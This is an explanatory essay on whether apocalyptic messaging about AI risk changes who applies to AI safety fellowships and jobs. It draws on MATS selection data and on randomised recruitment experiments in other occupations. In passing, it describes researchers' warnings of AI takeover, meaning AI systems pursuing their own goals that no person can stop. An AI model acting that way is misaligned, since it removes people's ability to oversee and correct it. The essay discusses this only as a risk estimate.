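# Does doom-framed messaging change who enters AI safety work?

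## What doom-framed messaging is and what it is said to do to recruitment

AI safety work is paid or full-time work meant to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it is technical research, in which people test language models for dangerous behaviour, study what happens inside them, and look for training methods that keep a system doing what its makers intended. Others write policy, run organisations or explain the subject to the public. The field is young and small. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did in 2025. The guide also cites an estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026, so there may soon be about as many newcomers as people already working in the field.

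AI safety is taking in many new people, and people in and around the field disagree about how to attract them. Some argue that apocalyptic messages attract people who are anxious, ideological and hurried, and put off those who are curious and technically strong. Others answer that the alarm reflects what well-informed people believe, and that serious people respond to it. No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to see either a doom message or a technical one and then tracked who applied, so both camps rely on indirect evidence.

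### How people enter the field

Entrants, people who start AI safety work or training for it, often begin with a video, a podcast or a book. 80,000 Hours describes such public projects as "often someone's first introduction to the topic", citing as an example *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human ability within a few years. Others come through a university group. MATS, now one of the most selective research fellowships, started as a part-time project run by Stanford students.

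A short course is the usual next step. The largest provider, BlueDot Impact, teaches an introductory course called AGI (artificial general intelligence) Strategy in five intensive days or five part-time weeks. For each unit, students read and write for three hours, then discuss the material for two hours with about eight peers. BlueDot Impact says it has more than 10,000 alumni and that a quarter of its graduates find what it calls impactful roles within six months.

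After that, places for would-be researchers quickly become scarce. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide, estimates that over 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, mostly experiments with the kind of neural network behind current language models. The guide sends beginners to ARENA, a month of engineering training, and then to part-time online fellowships such as SPAR, where people who applied to several projects had roughly a one-in-five chance of a place. MATS accepted about 5% of applicants for summer 2026, and Anthropic's fellowship took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025. Full-time fellows typically already have a first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or something equivalent, though the guide's evidence for this is anecdotal. People with both research and engineering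 skill can skip most of these steps and apply straight for jobs.

Employers are just as selective. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and attributed this to a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise juniors. So if a message changes who becomes interested in AI safety work, those people must still pass several rounds of selection to get a job, and few do.

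### Two ways of presenting the same field

Doom framing presents AI risk mainly as human extinction or takeover that is likely and soon, and calls for urgent action. Jacob Coxon gave a widely read example on 8 September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and urged researchers in the laboratories to consider demanding different conditions.

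Technical framing presents AI safety mainly as a set of concrete, interesting and tractable research problems. For example, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship in April, inviting researchers, engineers and practitioners to work on topics including evaluation, robustness, privacy-preserving methods and the oversight of AI agents. The opening of the announcement doesn't mention extinction, and the only time limits it gives are the programme's own dates.

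The two framings tend to appear at different stages of entering AI safety work. Doom framing is most common in public media, while fellowship applicants spend most of their time reading project descriptions. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg wrote in December 2026 of going through "mentor pages, project after project", and he was able to sort four programmes' offerings by research theme. Courses fall somewhere between public media and fellowships. BlueDot Impact promotes its introductory course by quoting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on AI surpassing almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027.

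Recruits may see several messages in sequence before they apply, which makes it hard to attribute their decision to any one of them. For example, a person may watch an alarming video in March, take a course in June and answer a dry research advertisement in September. The fellowship would record that the applicant responded to technical framing, while the applicant might well name the video as the reason they applied.

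### Level of risk, alarm and urgency

People arguing about "doomerism" often conflate how high a speaker thinks the risk is, how alarming the message is, and how urgently it calls for action. All three were high in a set of lectures that Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026.

Christiano is about as established and level-headed as anyone in the field. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center, former head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and former leader of alignment at OpenAI. At OpenAI he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

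His opening lecture, quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), began with "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control and no person could stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" over the three years if development continues as fast as possible. In the interview with Patel a few days later, he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%. His statement to the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" was more alarming than these estimates. He also said people should be trying to react immediately. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported his specific demand that laboratories stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security is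 too weak to prevent theft.

Elsewhere the three dimensions do not appear together. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research nonprofit Palisade Research, tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", which is alarming but gives no probability or deadline. MATS expressed urgency with very little alarm when it advertised its summer 2026 programme as work on one of the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained problems" and then offered mentorship, funding and computing power. An organisation can also recruit with a plain list of research topics even if some of its people think the risk is very high. A finding about one dimension therefore need not apply to the others. For example, vivid descriptions of death might put engineers off even if a sober estimate of a 10% risk does not.

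Much doom-framed messaging is not intended to recruit people. Christiano demanded that AI developers pause, and Coxon appealed to researchers already inside the laboratories. Any effect such messaging has on recruitment is a side effect on people outside its intended audience.

### How prominent the messages have become

A great many people now come across doom-framed messaging. Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared that with earlier resignations over safety: Jan Leike's from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. The argument had hardly changed. Lichtenberg argues that public anger over data centres had made the audience receptive, and that a belief can spread because people keep encountering it, whether or not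 it is true. If so, the size of the audience is weak evidence of the warning's quality. View counts also don't show how many viewers then looked for a job in the field, and nobody seems to have published that number.

Organisations have begun to produce such messages deliberately. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that for about a decade wealthy donors funded nonprofits and grants aimed at elite institutions, which built a pipeline of talent into laboratories, universities, think tanks and government. Several groups now try to reach the general public through online video. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, worked with creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while the videos on ControlAI's own channel had drawn about 8,000 in total.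 Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI risk, told an audience in Berkeley about a video that flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in its title, after which it reached 10 million views.

Spartz was speaking to the first class of the Frame Fellowship, a residential programme in San Francisco for people who make online content about AI. One of its founders reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 pieces of content in eight weeks early in 2026 and drew an estimated seven million views. A second class of 14 followed in September. Frame covers more than doom. The first fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which included automation at work as well as catastrophe. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* lists the second class. One fellow plans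 a series in which each episode covers a potential apocalypse and looks for the people working on a cure. Another, a software engineer leaving Oracle, wants to make long technical explainers on how models think. A third fellow went to MATS to help it widen its supply of research talent, which is the programme's most direct link between mass media and technical recruitment.

### The claim, in four parts

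"Doom messaging attracts the wrong people" is too loose to check. It becomes checkable as a comparison. Suppose a fellowship advertises the same places twice, once with doom framing and once with technical framing, to similar audiences. The critics are then committed to four predictions:

1. The doom advertisement draws a larger share of anxious applicants, those high in neuroticism, the personality trait of feeling worry and other negative emotions easily and often.
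2. It draws a larger share of ideological applicants, who arrive committed to a cause and its conclusions and are slow to revise them.
3. It draws a larger share of people who seek urgency for its own sake, who like a crisis and would drop a degree or a job to join one.
4. It draws fewer curious, technically strong people, because the drama repels them or because they take it as a sign of poor thinking.

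Each of these predictions can be true or false independently of the others. If a doom message added a hundred anxious applicants to the pool without losing one good engineer, the first prediction would hold and the fourth would fail. The main harm would then be the time it takes to sort applications. The loss described in the fourth prediction is worse, because a selection committee can't choose someone who never applied. It is also the hardest to observe. Personality surveys can describe the people who joined, and studies of which arguments interest machine-learning researchers give some hint about the rest, but there is little record of the people who turned away.

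80,000 Hours raises a concern similar to the fourth worry when it warns that the most capable people in an audience "might be easier to discourage" because they have high standards and good alternatives. But its warning is about bad first impressions in general, not doom framing. It also thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one poor introduction, though it concedes that those who never get involved are hard to survey.

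The third prediction is hard to test because the same behaviour can be interpreted in different ways. Soon after graduating, the founder of Frame read *AI 2027*, turned down a six-figure consulting offer, left his home in Los Angeles and took the first place he could find in the Bay Area. A critic could call that a taste for urgency, while someone who shares his view of the risk would call it a proportionate response. A test would therefore need a measure of the taste for urgency that does not simply count sudden career changes.

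### The case for saying it plainly

Defenders of alarming messages first argue that the messages are sincere. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and wrote that senior people soften their language in the press but express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported replies from two of his former colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on overseeing AI systems, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, which makes him a poor example of what critics suspect, that the companies talk up their products to raise valuations and invite favourable regulation.

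If these people mean what they say, a recruiter who talks only about interesting puzzles leaves out the reason many of them do the work. Defenders can add that a candidate put off by a job's stated purpose may be someone the employer doesn't need. Forlini thought Coxon's post was more likely to create anxiety than change, but objected mainly to its vagueness and still wanted to hear from credible insiders.

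However, a warning can be sincere, even correct, and still draw a disproportionately anxious crowd. Defenders also say that alarm brings in serious people, but their evidence is mostly life stories. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that he already feared human extinction from superintelligent AI when he went to study under Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. He hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that hardly anyone was thinking about it. His case shows that someone can start a technical career already fearing extinction. But his concern began in 2012 with a series of online lectures on deep learning by Geoffrey Hinton, and he drew the frightening conclusion himself.

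## How a message changes who applies and who is hired

Krueger had reached his conclusions before any recruiter spoke to him, and he would probably have gone to study under Bengio whatever the advertisement said. Other people wouldn't take a job in AI safety on any terms. A recruitment message matters for people who might or might not apply, and its effect on the workforce depends on who they are and what happens to them during hiring.

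### The decision to apply

An application is a small bet. The applicant gives up some time and peace of mind, call it c, for a chance p of winning a place. If the place is worth G to them and their best alternative is worth O, applying makes sense when

p × (G − O) > c

Applicants estimate all four quantities themselves, partly from the message. Someone who thinks they have a 5% chance of getting a place and expects the application to take ten hours will apply only if the place seems worth at least 200 hours more of their time than their alternative.

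Doom framing raises G for people who want to help prevent a catastrophe. It also lowers O for anyone who believes the deadline, because a doctorate whose benefits start in 2033 is worth little if AI takes over in 2029. Technical framing raises G for people who like the problems, and it may raise p for those who recognise the work as something they can do. In these terms, the critics claim that doom framing raises G − O most for anxious, ideological and urgency-seeking people and reduces it for curious, technically strong ones, who may take an overwrought advertisement as a sign of overwrought colleagues. The model leaves open whether the critics are right. Strong engineers have good offers elsewhere, which makes O high, but they also have a better chance of getting in.

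Programmes already adjust these terms on purpose. MATS offers fellows in its winter 2027 cohort $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, which raises G. In 2023 it also tried to deter some people. Critics worried that such programmes would train people who went on to make AI more powerful, and MATS replied that it kept its grants well below what its median fellow could earn from an industry internship and made applicants engage with complex safety questions. Its guidance for summer 2026 applicants welcomed the possibility that some highly able candidates would rule themselves out. A programme may therefore be content to lose some strong candidates if they don't share its purpose.

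Many applicants are keen enough that they would probably apply after reading almost any advertisement. Drew, Vaughan, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2024) reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 35% of the alumni they surveyed would have taken part for no stipend. They also warned of survivorship bias, since people who found the stipend too low never became alumni. MATS had heard of one such person. Surveys of current fellows similarly miss people who were put off by an advertisement's wording.

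### From applicants to a workforce

The make-up of the workforce depends on who applies, whom programmes and employers choose from the applicants (screening), how the job or the people around it change someone (the effect of the work), and who leaves the field (attrition). The claim about doom framing is that it changes who applies. That would be a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins them rather than from what happens to people after they join.

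A survey of people now working in AI safety reflects the combined effect of who applies, who is hired, how the job changes them and who leaves. Suppose such a survey found them more anxious than comparable professionals by a standardised difference (d) of 0.2. This is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation; about 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. Alarming advertisements might have drawn applicants who were 0.3 more anxious, after which interviewers turned down some of the most anxious and the job changed nobody. Or the applicants might have been no more anxious than their peers until two years of insecure short contracts made them 0.3 more anxious, and then the worst affected quit. Either would produce a difference of 0.2, but rewriting the advertisements would help only in the first case. A survey that found no difference would be just as hard to interpret, since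 doom framing may have drawn in anxious people who have since left.

MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, so a survey of today's field would miss most of the remaining quarter or so. Alumni surveys are a poor substitute because they can be skewed too. MATS (2026), an analysis of the programme's selection data, warns that its own alumni survey is opt-in and over-represents the engaged and successful. To isolate the message's effect, a researcher has to compare people who saw different wordings, measuring them when they apply and before any screening. Some recruitment experiments in other occupations have done this.

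### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a fellowship has 40 places and can advertise them with message A or message B. Message A brings 1,000 applicants, of whom 5% are strong, and message B brings 500, of whom 10% are strong. The fellowship sets a test that 80% of strong applicants and 10% of the others pass, then draws its entrants at random from those who pass.

| | Message A | Message B |
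|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Strong applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Strong applicants who pass | 40 | 40 |
| Other applicants who pass | 95 | 45 |
| Strong share of those who pass | 30% | 47% |
| Strong entrants among 40 | about 12 | about 19 |

Both messages attract 50 strong applicants, but message A also attracts 500 extra applicants who are not strong. Fifty of those 500 pass the test and compete for the same places, so the fellowship ends up with seven fewer strong entrants under message A.

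A strong applicant is eight times as likely to pass the test as any other applicant. Whichever message the fellowship used, the ratio of strong applicants to others is therefore eight times as high among those who pass as among those who apply. With message A, the ratio rises from 1:19 to 8:19. With message B, it rises from 1:9 to 8:9. The test greatly improves both pools, but the ratio with message B is still just over twice the ratio with message A.

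The acceptance rate is misleading here. It is 4% with message A and 8% with message B, so the fellowship looks twice as selective with message A, even though that message produces the weaker cohort.

Better screening narrows the gap between the messages. If every strong applicant passed and nobody else did, each message would yield 50 people for 40 places, and every entrant would be strong. With a test that 95% of strong applicants and 1% of the others pass, message A gives about 33 strong entrants and message B about 37. A fellowship can also narrow the gap by being stricter. If only 50% of strong applicants and 2% of the others pass, message A gives about 23 strong entrants and message B about 25, but only 34 people pass with message B, so six places stay empty.

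Message A might also reach strong people whom message B misses, which is the usual argument for mass media. Suppose it brings in 50 more of them, making 100 strong applicants out of 1,050. With the original test, about 18 of the 40 entrants are then strong, almost as many as with message B. To match message B, it would need about 106 strong applicants, a little over twice as many as message B brings in, because it also brings in a little over twice as many of everyone else. If the test were perfect and the fellowship had 80 places, message A could fill all 80 with strong people, while message B could fill only 50. Reach is therefore most valuable to a large programme that screens well, while the mix of applicants matters more for a small programme that screens badly.

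This example illustrates much of the disagreement about doom framing. Critics think it works like message A as first described, attracting more applicants without increasing the number of talented ones. Defenders think the extra applicants include strong people who would never have opened a dry list of research topics.

### Small shifts in the average

People vary by degree in how strong and how anxious they are, and a message is more likely to shift the average applicant slightly than to attract a separate type of person. A slight shift looks negligible in the middle of the distribution. Suppose neuroticism among applicants follows a bell curve, and a new message raises the average by 0.2 standard deviations without changing the spread. The old and new groups would still overlap by 92%, and a random applicant from the new group would score higher on neuroticism than a random applicant from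 the old group only 56% of the time.

The extremes change more. The share of applicants more than one standard deviation above the old average rises from 16% to 21%, because that mark is now only 0.8 standard deviations above the new average. For two standard deviations, the share rises from 2.3% to 3.6%, and for three it nearly doubles, from 0.13% to 0.26%. An interviewer who met 1,000 applicants each year would see about 36 very anxious people instead of about 23. They might conclude that the new advertisement attracts a different sort of person, even though almost the whole pool looks as it did before.

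The same arithmetic applies to a fall in average ability, which should worry a recruiter more. Drew, Gil, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, argued that fellows' expected impact is "long-tailed", so most of the programme's value comes from developing the most promising few. If doom framing lowered average ability by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of applicants more than two standard deviations above the old average would fall from 2.3% to 1.4%, a loss of nearly two-fifths.

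A larger applicant pool can make up for a lower average. A message that lowered the average by 0.2 but doubled the pool would bring in about 28 people beyond the +2 mark, compared with 23 under the old message, and about as many beyond +3 as before. The programme would have to find those 28 among 2,000 applicants. These figures also depend on the spread staying the same. A message that attracted both unusually anxious and unusually calm people could put more applicants at both ends of the distribution without changing the average.

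### Screening at MATS

MATS has published enough selection data to compare with this model. Drew, Gil and colleagues reported that it accepted 69 of 461 applicants, about 15%, into its training phase in summer 2023. The rate was again 15% the following winter, with 429 applicants. MATS now tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4–7%. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of MATS's unsigned analysis of its records, reports 126 offers to 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.7%.

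Applications had risen about fivefold since winter 2023-24, while places had roughly doubled. As the worked example shows, we can't judge from a falling acceptance rate whether the additional applicants were good. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, so that year's advertisement can't have been what first drew them in.

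MATS has at least once faced the choice between message A and message B. It used to advertise mainly by word of mouth and on job boards and forums that people in AI safety already read. For summer 2023 it added a post on Twitter and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. MATS expected "some lowering of average applicant quality as a result", though it had not yet seen many applicants from those sources when it wrote this. The forecast concerned the channel rather than the tone of the message, since either a calm or an alarming explanation on TikTok would have reached outsiders.

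In summer 2026, a language model screened the initial forms and rejected fewer than one in ten applicants. A language model also graded the remaining applications against rubrics, and 804 people advanced, mostly on those scores. They chose mentors to apply to, and the mentors put 189 of them on their ranked lists. In the largest track, for experimental work, research skill made up 50% of the score, technical execution (machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics) 35%, and soft skills 15%. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* lists what else the programme collected: a coding test, a test of research taste, the applicant's previous involvement in AI safety, and the order in which they ranked the risks from AI. Depending on the mentor, applicants also faced interviews, work tests and reference checks.

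Of the traits in the critics' claim, MATS's screening tests technical strength most closely. It measures curiosity mainly through what curious people produce, such as papers and projects. None of the listed scores covers anxiety or a taste for urgency. If those traits are unrelated to the ones MATS scores, screening won't change their average levels, so if applicants are on average 0.2 standard deviations more anxious, the fellows will be too. An interviewer might notice that an applicant is in distress, but might equally favor one who seems driven.

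Ideology is harder to interpret, because MATS selects for something that resembles it. The programme compares each applicant's ranking of AI risks with a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants whose answers matched most closely, and 3.8% of those whose answers matched least. The association is modest (a correlation of 0.14), and much of it arises before mentors see the applications. Applicants who know the field well may also do better for other reasons. But MATS openly asks for people "genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance" who already know the main models of AI risk. A MATS organiser, replying to comments on the winter 2023-24 retrospective, was pleased to report that mentors rated the median fellow's "value alignment" at 8 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who was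 partly motivated by the cause but might drop it if it became too inconvenient.

The ideological recruit the critics describe would do well on both measures. That person is a problem because they are slow to change their mind, and a ranking of risks can't show whether someone worked out the order or memorised it. If doom framing does bring in more true believers, this part of the process is more likely to help them than to stop them.

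The technical side of the screening is also far from perfect. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examined a commercial coding test in three cohorts. The test predicted admission fairly well: a randomly chosen successful applicant had a 70% to 78% chance of having outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, compared with 50% if scores were unrelated to admission. Among admitted fellows, however, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings (between −0.18 and +0.02).

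Only admitted fellows get ratings, and a mediocre coder who was admitted usually had something else to offer. Selection of this kind can hide a real relationship or create a false one. In two of the three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for commitment to the mission (correlations of −0.29 and −0.33, in groups of about 57 and 70). A committee that admits people for outstanding code or for outstanding commitment would produce this pattern even if the two were unrelated among applicants, so the correlations don't prove that good engineers care less about the mission.

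MATS reports that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings across three cohorts. Scores based on this data are good at identifying applicants whom mentors will almost never want, but much less useful for ranking the good ones. If an alarming video brings in 500 people who have never written a program, the scoring removes nearly all of them with little effort. Plausible but mediocre applicants are harder to screen out and can dilute a cohort, so a message that attracts many of them does more damage than one would expect from the number of applicants alone.

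MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* found that mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though the programme added a central review for the last one. It concluded that the applicant pool probably now limits the quality of fellows more than screening does. If so, the wording of an advertisement would matter more than another test. But the evidence is thin, because mentors change between cohorts and may grade fellows against one another. The share of fellows rated 8 or higher was also larger in the latest cohort (40%) than in the earliest (22%).

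Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, wrote when its acceptance rate was about 15% that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. Such a programme could lose a few strong applicants to an off-putting message and still fill every place with someone good. The loss would matter only if those applicants were among the very best, who MATS believes account for most of the value.

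## What recruitment experiments in other occupations found

MATS's records can't show who would have applied after reading a different advertisement. Researchers have tested the effect of wording in other occupations by randomly varying recruitment messages for health workers in Zambia, police officers in Tennessee, social workers in England and engineers in Germany. In each case, a sentence or two changed who applied, at least among some of the people who saw it. In Zambia and England, the researchers also tracked the recruits after they started work.

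These experiments are direct evidence that wording can matter, but only indirect evidence about doom framing, because none tested a warning of catastrophe. The closest ones compared appeals to a mission with appeals to personal gain, or compared telling people that nearly everyone succeeds at a job with telling them that many don't.

### Career prospects and community service in Zambia

In 2010 Zambia's government created a civil-service job that involved visiting households in remote areas, giving basic care and referring the sick to clinics. Until then charities and religious groups had done this work, often with volunteers. Officials hoped that career prospects would attract skilled people, but feared that those people would care less about their neighbours. Defenders of doom framing could similarly worry that technical framing recruits people who like the puzzles but don't share the purpose.

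*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested the officials' fear by randomly assigning 48 districts to one of two posters for the same job. In half the districts, the poster was headlined "Become a community health worker to gain skills and boost your career!" and listed higher-level jobs, such as nurse, that a recruit might reach. In the other half, it was headlined "Want to serve your community?" and promised skills for protecting the health of family and neighbours.

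The two posters drew similar numbers of applicants. Among the 1,585 who came to an interview, those from the career districts had better school exam results (a standardised difference of about 0.2), and more of them hoped for a higher-ranked job in the health ministry (25% against 19%). They also scored lower on a measure of concern for the community, though that gap could easily be due to chance. Local panels then chose two people for each health post, giving most weight to exam results. The people chosen in the career districts still had better exam results than those chosen elsewhere, and the two groups scored the same on concern for the community.

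Ashraf and colleagues gave every recruit the same information about careers during a year of joint training, to rule out the possibility that some would work harder simply because they had been promised promotion. After the training, the two groups described the benefits of the job in much the same way, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied. Over the next 18 months, recruits from the career districts each made 94 more household visits than the others, a difference of 29%, and organised about twice as many community meetings. In their areas, about 30% more women gave birth at a health centre. About 16% of young children there were underweight, compared with 21% elsewhere, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weaker than for the visits.

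Exam results and the other traits the researchers measured explained less than half of the gap in visits. The career poster evidently attracted people with useful qualities that didn't appear in their applications. A fellowship that loses such applicants can't easily make up for it with better scoring, because it doesn't know which qualities to score.

### Average and marginal applicants

Marginal applicants are people who apply after seeing one recruitment message but wouldn't have applied after seeing the other. They account for any difference between the two applicant pools, and they can be very different from the average applicant.

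Ashraf and colleagues explain their result with a model in which people differ in ability and in how much they care about the community. The health job pays a fixed wage, while farmers and traders keep whatever extra they earn, so abler people have better alternatives. A very able person therefore applies only if they care a lot about the community. Career prospects make the job more attractive to everybody, so they draw in abler people, but those people still have to care about the community to give up their good alternatives. Someone of modest ability gives up little, and the prospect of promotion may be enough to persuade them to apply.

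The officials were therefore right about the average applicant but wrong about the people they were likely to hire. This result depended on how the panels chose recruits. If they had drawn names at random, recruits from the career districts would have cared slightly less about the community than recruits from the other districts.

The same reasoning applies to doom framing. Suppose an alarming message works by making people so worried that their other options seem unimportant. Strong engineers have the best options, so it would take the most worry to recruit them. The strongest recruits would then be among the most worried, and a fellowship that picked the strongest applicants would also be picking worried ones. In Zambia this kind of selection helped the employer, which wanted people who cared about the community. Critics and defenders of doom framing disagree partly over whether an employer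 should want alarmed recruits. People may also give up good jobs because they find the research more interesting, in which case the model predicts that the strongest recruits will be unusually curious.

### Why an appeal to service can fail

In Chattanooga, Tennessee, the traditional appeal to public service seems to have added hardly any police applicants. In *More Than Public Service*, Linos (2018) took about 22,000 households from a list of registered voters and sent nearly 10,000 of them one of four postcards, chosen at random, inviting them to apply. The rest received nothing. The Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy that ran such trials with several cities, gives the application rates in *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019). They were 0.21% with no card, 0.32% with a card about service, 0.44% with one about impact, 0.56% with one about a long-term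 career, and 0.60% with one headed "Are you up for the challenge?"

The career and challenge cards thus nearly tripled applications, but from a very low base. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Changing Police Recruitment Messages Attracts a Larger and More Diverse Applicant Pool*, a summary of the study, reports 73 applicants in total, eight of whom joined the force after receiving a card. The rates imply about 15 applicants from the challenge card and about eight from the service card. That difference is too small to establish that the challenge card works better than the service card, though the challenge card clearly works better than sending nothing. Applicants who had received a card did as well on tests as those who hadn't and were no more likely to drop out, but with so few people, the study could have detected only a large difference.

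The most likely explanation is that the department had emphasized service in its advertising for years. The Behavioral Insights Team suggests that the department may already have reached the people who respond to that appeal, so only a new message could bring in anyone new. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, Linos argues that an effective message gives new, realistic information about the job that matters to the kind of person the employer wants.

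Relying on serving officers' answers would have misled the department about how to recruit. When the Behavioral Insights Team asked 1,194 officers why they had taken the job, a wish to help people in the community ranked highest. Officers who had joined under the old message naturally endorsed it. Surveys of AI safety researchers have the same weakness because they miss engineers who heard a warning about extinction and chose other work.

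If novelty was what worked in Chattanooga, the best message for AI safety depends on what the audience has already heard, and either framing could work better. A machine-learning researcher who has seen Coxon's post several times may learn nothing from another warning, but might be surprised to hear that the field has well-defined experiments to run. Someone who has seen only dry lists of research topics might be moved by a frank statement of the risk.

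Results from other cities also suggest that no single message works best everywhere. In South Bend, Indiana, the best postcard was about identity, and in Tacoma, Washington, it was about belonging. In Portland, Oregon, a card that listed the salary did better than one about serving the neighbourhood. In Washington, D.C., a challenge card with a photograph of a male officer seems to have put men off. The Behavioral Insights Team pooled results from the three cities where it had tested comparable service and challenge cards, covering 106,253 people. The challenge card did better overall, but only the service card significantly raised the share of applicants who were Black. In Chattanooga, the career and challenge cards had worked especially well for people of colour.

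Some evidence also favours appeals to a mission. *Motivational signals in public sector job advertisements*, a study that combined German job advertisements with a survey of 1,863 recruiters, found that advertisements with more prosocial language tended to receive better applications. The study did not randomise the wording, so employers who write this way may simply offer better jobs. Still, the finding is a reason not to read the police trials as proof that talk of a mission repels good people. The service cards in those trials mostly failed to attract applicants rather than driving them away.

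### Telling applicants that many people fall short

An experiment in English social work comes closest to testing whether bad news can attract able people. Delfino (2021), in *Breaking Gender Barriers*, worked with an organisation that hires people without social work training, places them with local authorities for two years, and wanted more men. In 2017, the organisation emailed candidates who had registered an interest and invited them to apply. Some emails said that 66% of a past group of workers had earned one of the two highest grades for their work with families, while others said 89%. Both figures came from the organisation's records. These emails also included a photograph of a male or female worker, and the worker's sex made no clear difference to men's applications. Other candidates received an email with neither a figure nor a photograph.

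Of the 5,417 candidates, 1,013 were men. About 52% of the men who read the 89% figure applied, and reading the 66% figure instead raised that rate by 7 percentage points. Among the men who applied, 16% of those who had read the 66% figure received a job offer, compared with about 10% of those who had read the 89% figure. Women's application rate barely changed.

Delfino then followed the men who took the job. Over two years, those who had read the 66% figure scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher on assessments than those who had read 89%, and they were no more likely to quit. This result is suggestive at best because the comparison included only 43 men. Assuming the message changed nothing for men who would have applied anyway, Delfino estimates that the marginal recruits, the extra men it brought in, were about two-thirds of a standard deviation better. That estimate is consistent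 with the average difference of 0.25 if roughly three in eight of the hires were marginal.

Much of the effect on quality may come from the cheerful 89% message attracting weak applicants who thought anyone could do the job, rather than from difficulty attracting talent. Men who read the 89% figure had an offer rate 9 percentage points below that of men who got the plain email, a bigger gap than the one between the 89% and 66% groups. On these numbers, men who read the 66% figure did no better than men who read no figure. There was some sign of more talent at the very top of the 66% group, but it wasn't statistically clear.

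To find out how people understood the figures, Delfino showed the emails to the following year's applicants and to a separate online sample. After reading 89%, men who rated their own ability below average expected to do about as well as the others. After reading 66%, they expected to do worse. Men thus took the lower figure as a sign that success in this job depends on ability. Delfino (2024), in *Bridging the gender gap*, reports that they didn't take it to mean that the daily tasks were harder or that a place would be easier to get. The survey is better at explaining why weak candidates might hesitate than why strong ones applied, since the strong men's expectations of themselves hardly changed. Delfino suggests that the strong men saw room to improve on what others had achieved.

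Men who knew little about social work responded most. So did men with degrees in subjects where pay varies widely, so that the talented ones could earn much more in other jobs. Machine-learning engineers are an extreme case, so if the pattern carries over, they should care a good deal about whether skill makes a difference in AI safety work.

### Beginners and experienced applicants

Among these experiments, *How to Attract Talent?* (Fuchs, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) covers the occupations closest to AI safety and tests the smallest change of wording. It used 105 advertisements for scientific and technical jobs at the German unit of a large European semiconductor firm. Each advertisement ran for 30 days, split into three ten-day periods in random order. The introduction ended with a sentence about personal and salary growth in one period, a sentence about flexibility and private life in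 another, and neither in the third. The firm already mentioned both benefits in a long list further down, so the experiment changed only their emphasis.

Across all 105 advertisements, neither sentence had a statistically significant effect on the number of applications. But in the 32 entry-level advertisements, the growth sentence raised applications by about 34% and the flexibility sentence by about 44%, or some four or five extra applicants per advertisement over a month. Neither sentence had a detectable effect for jobs that required experience.

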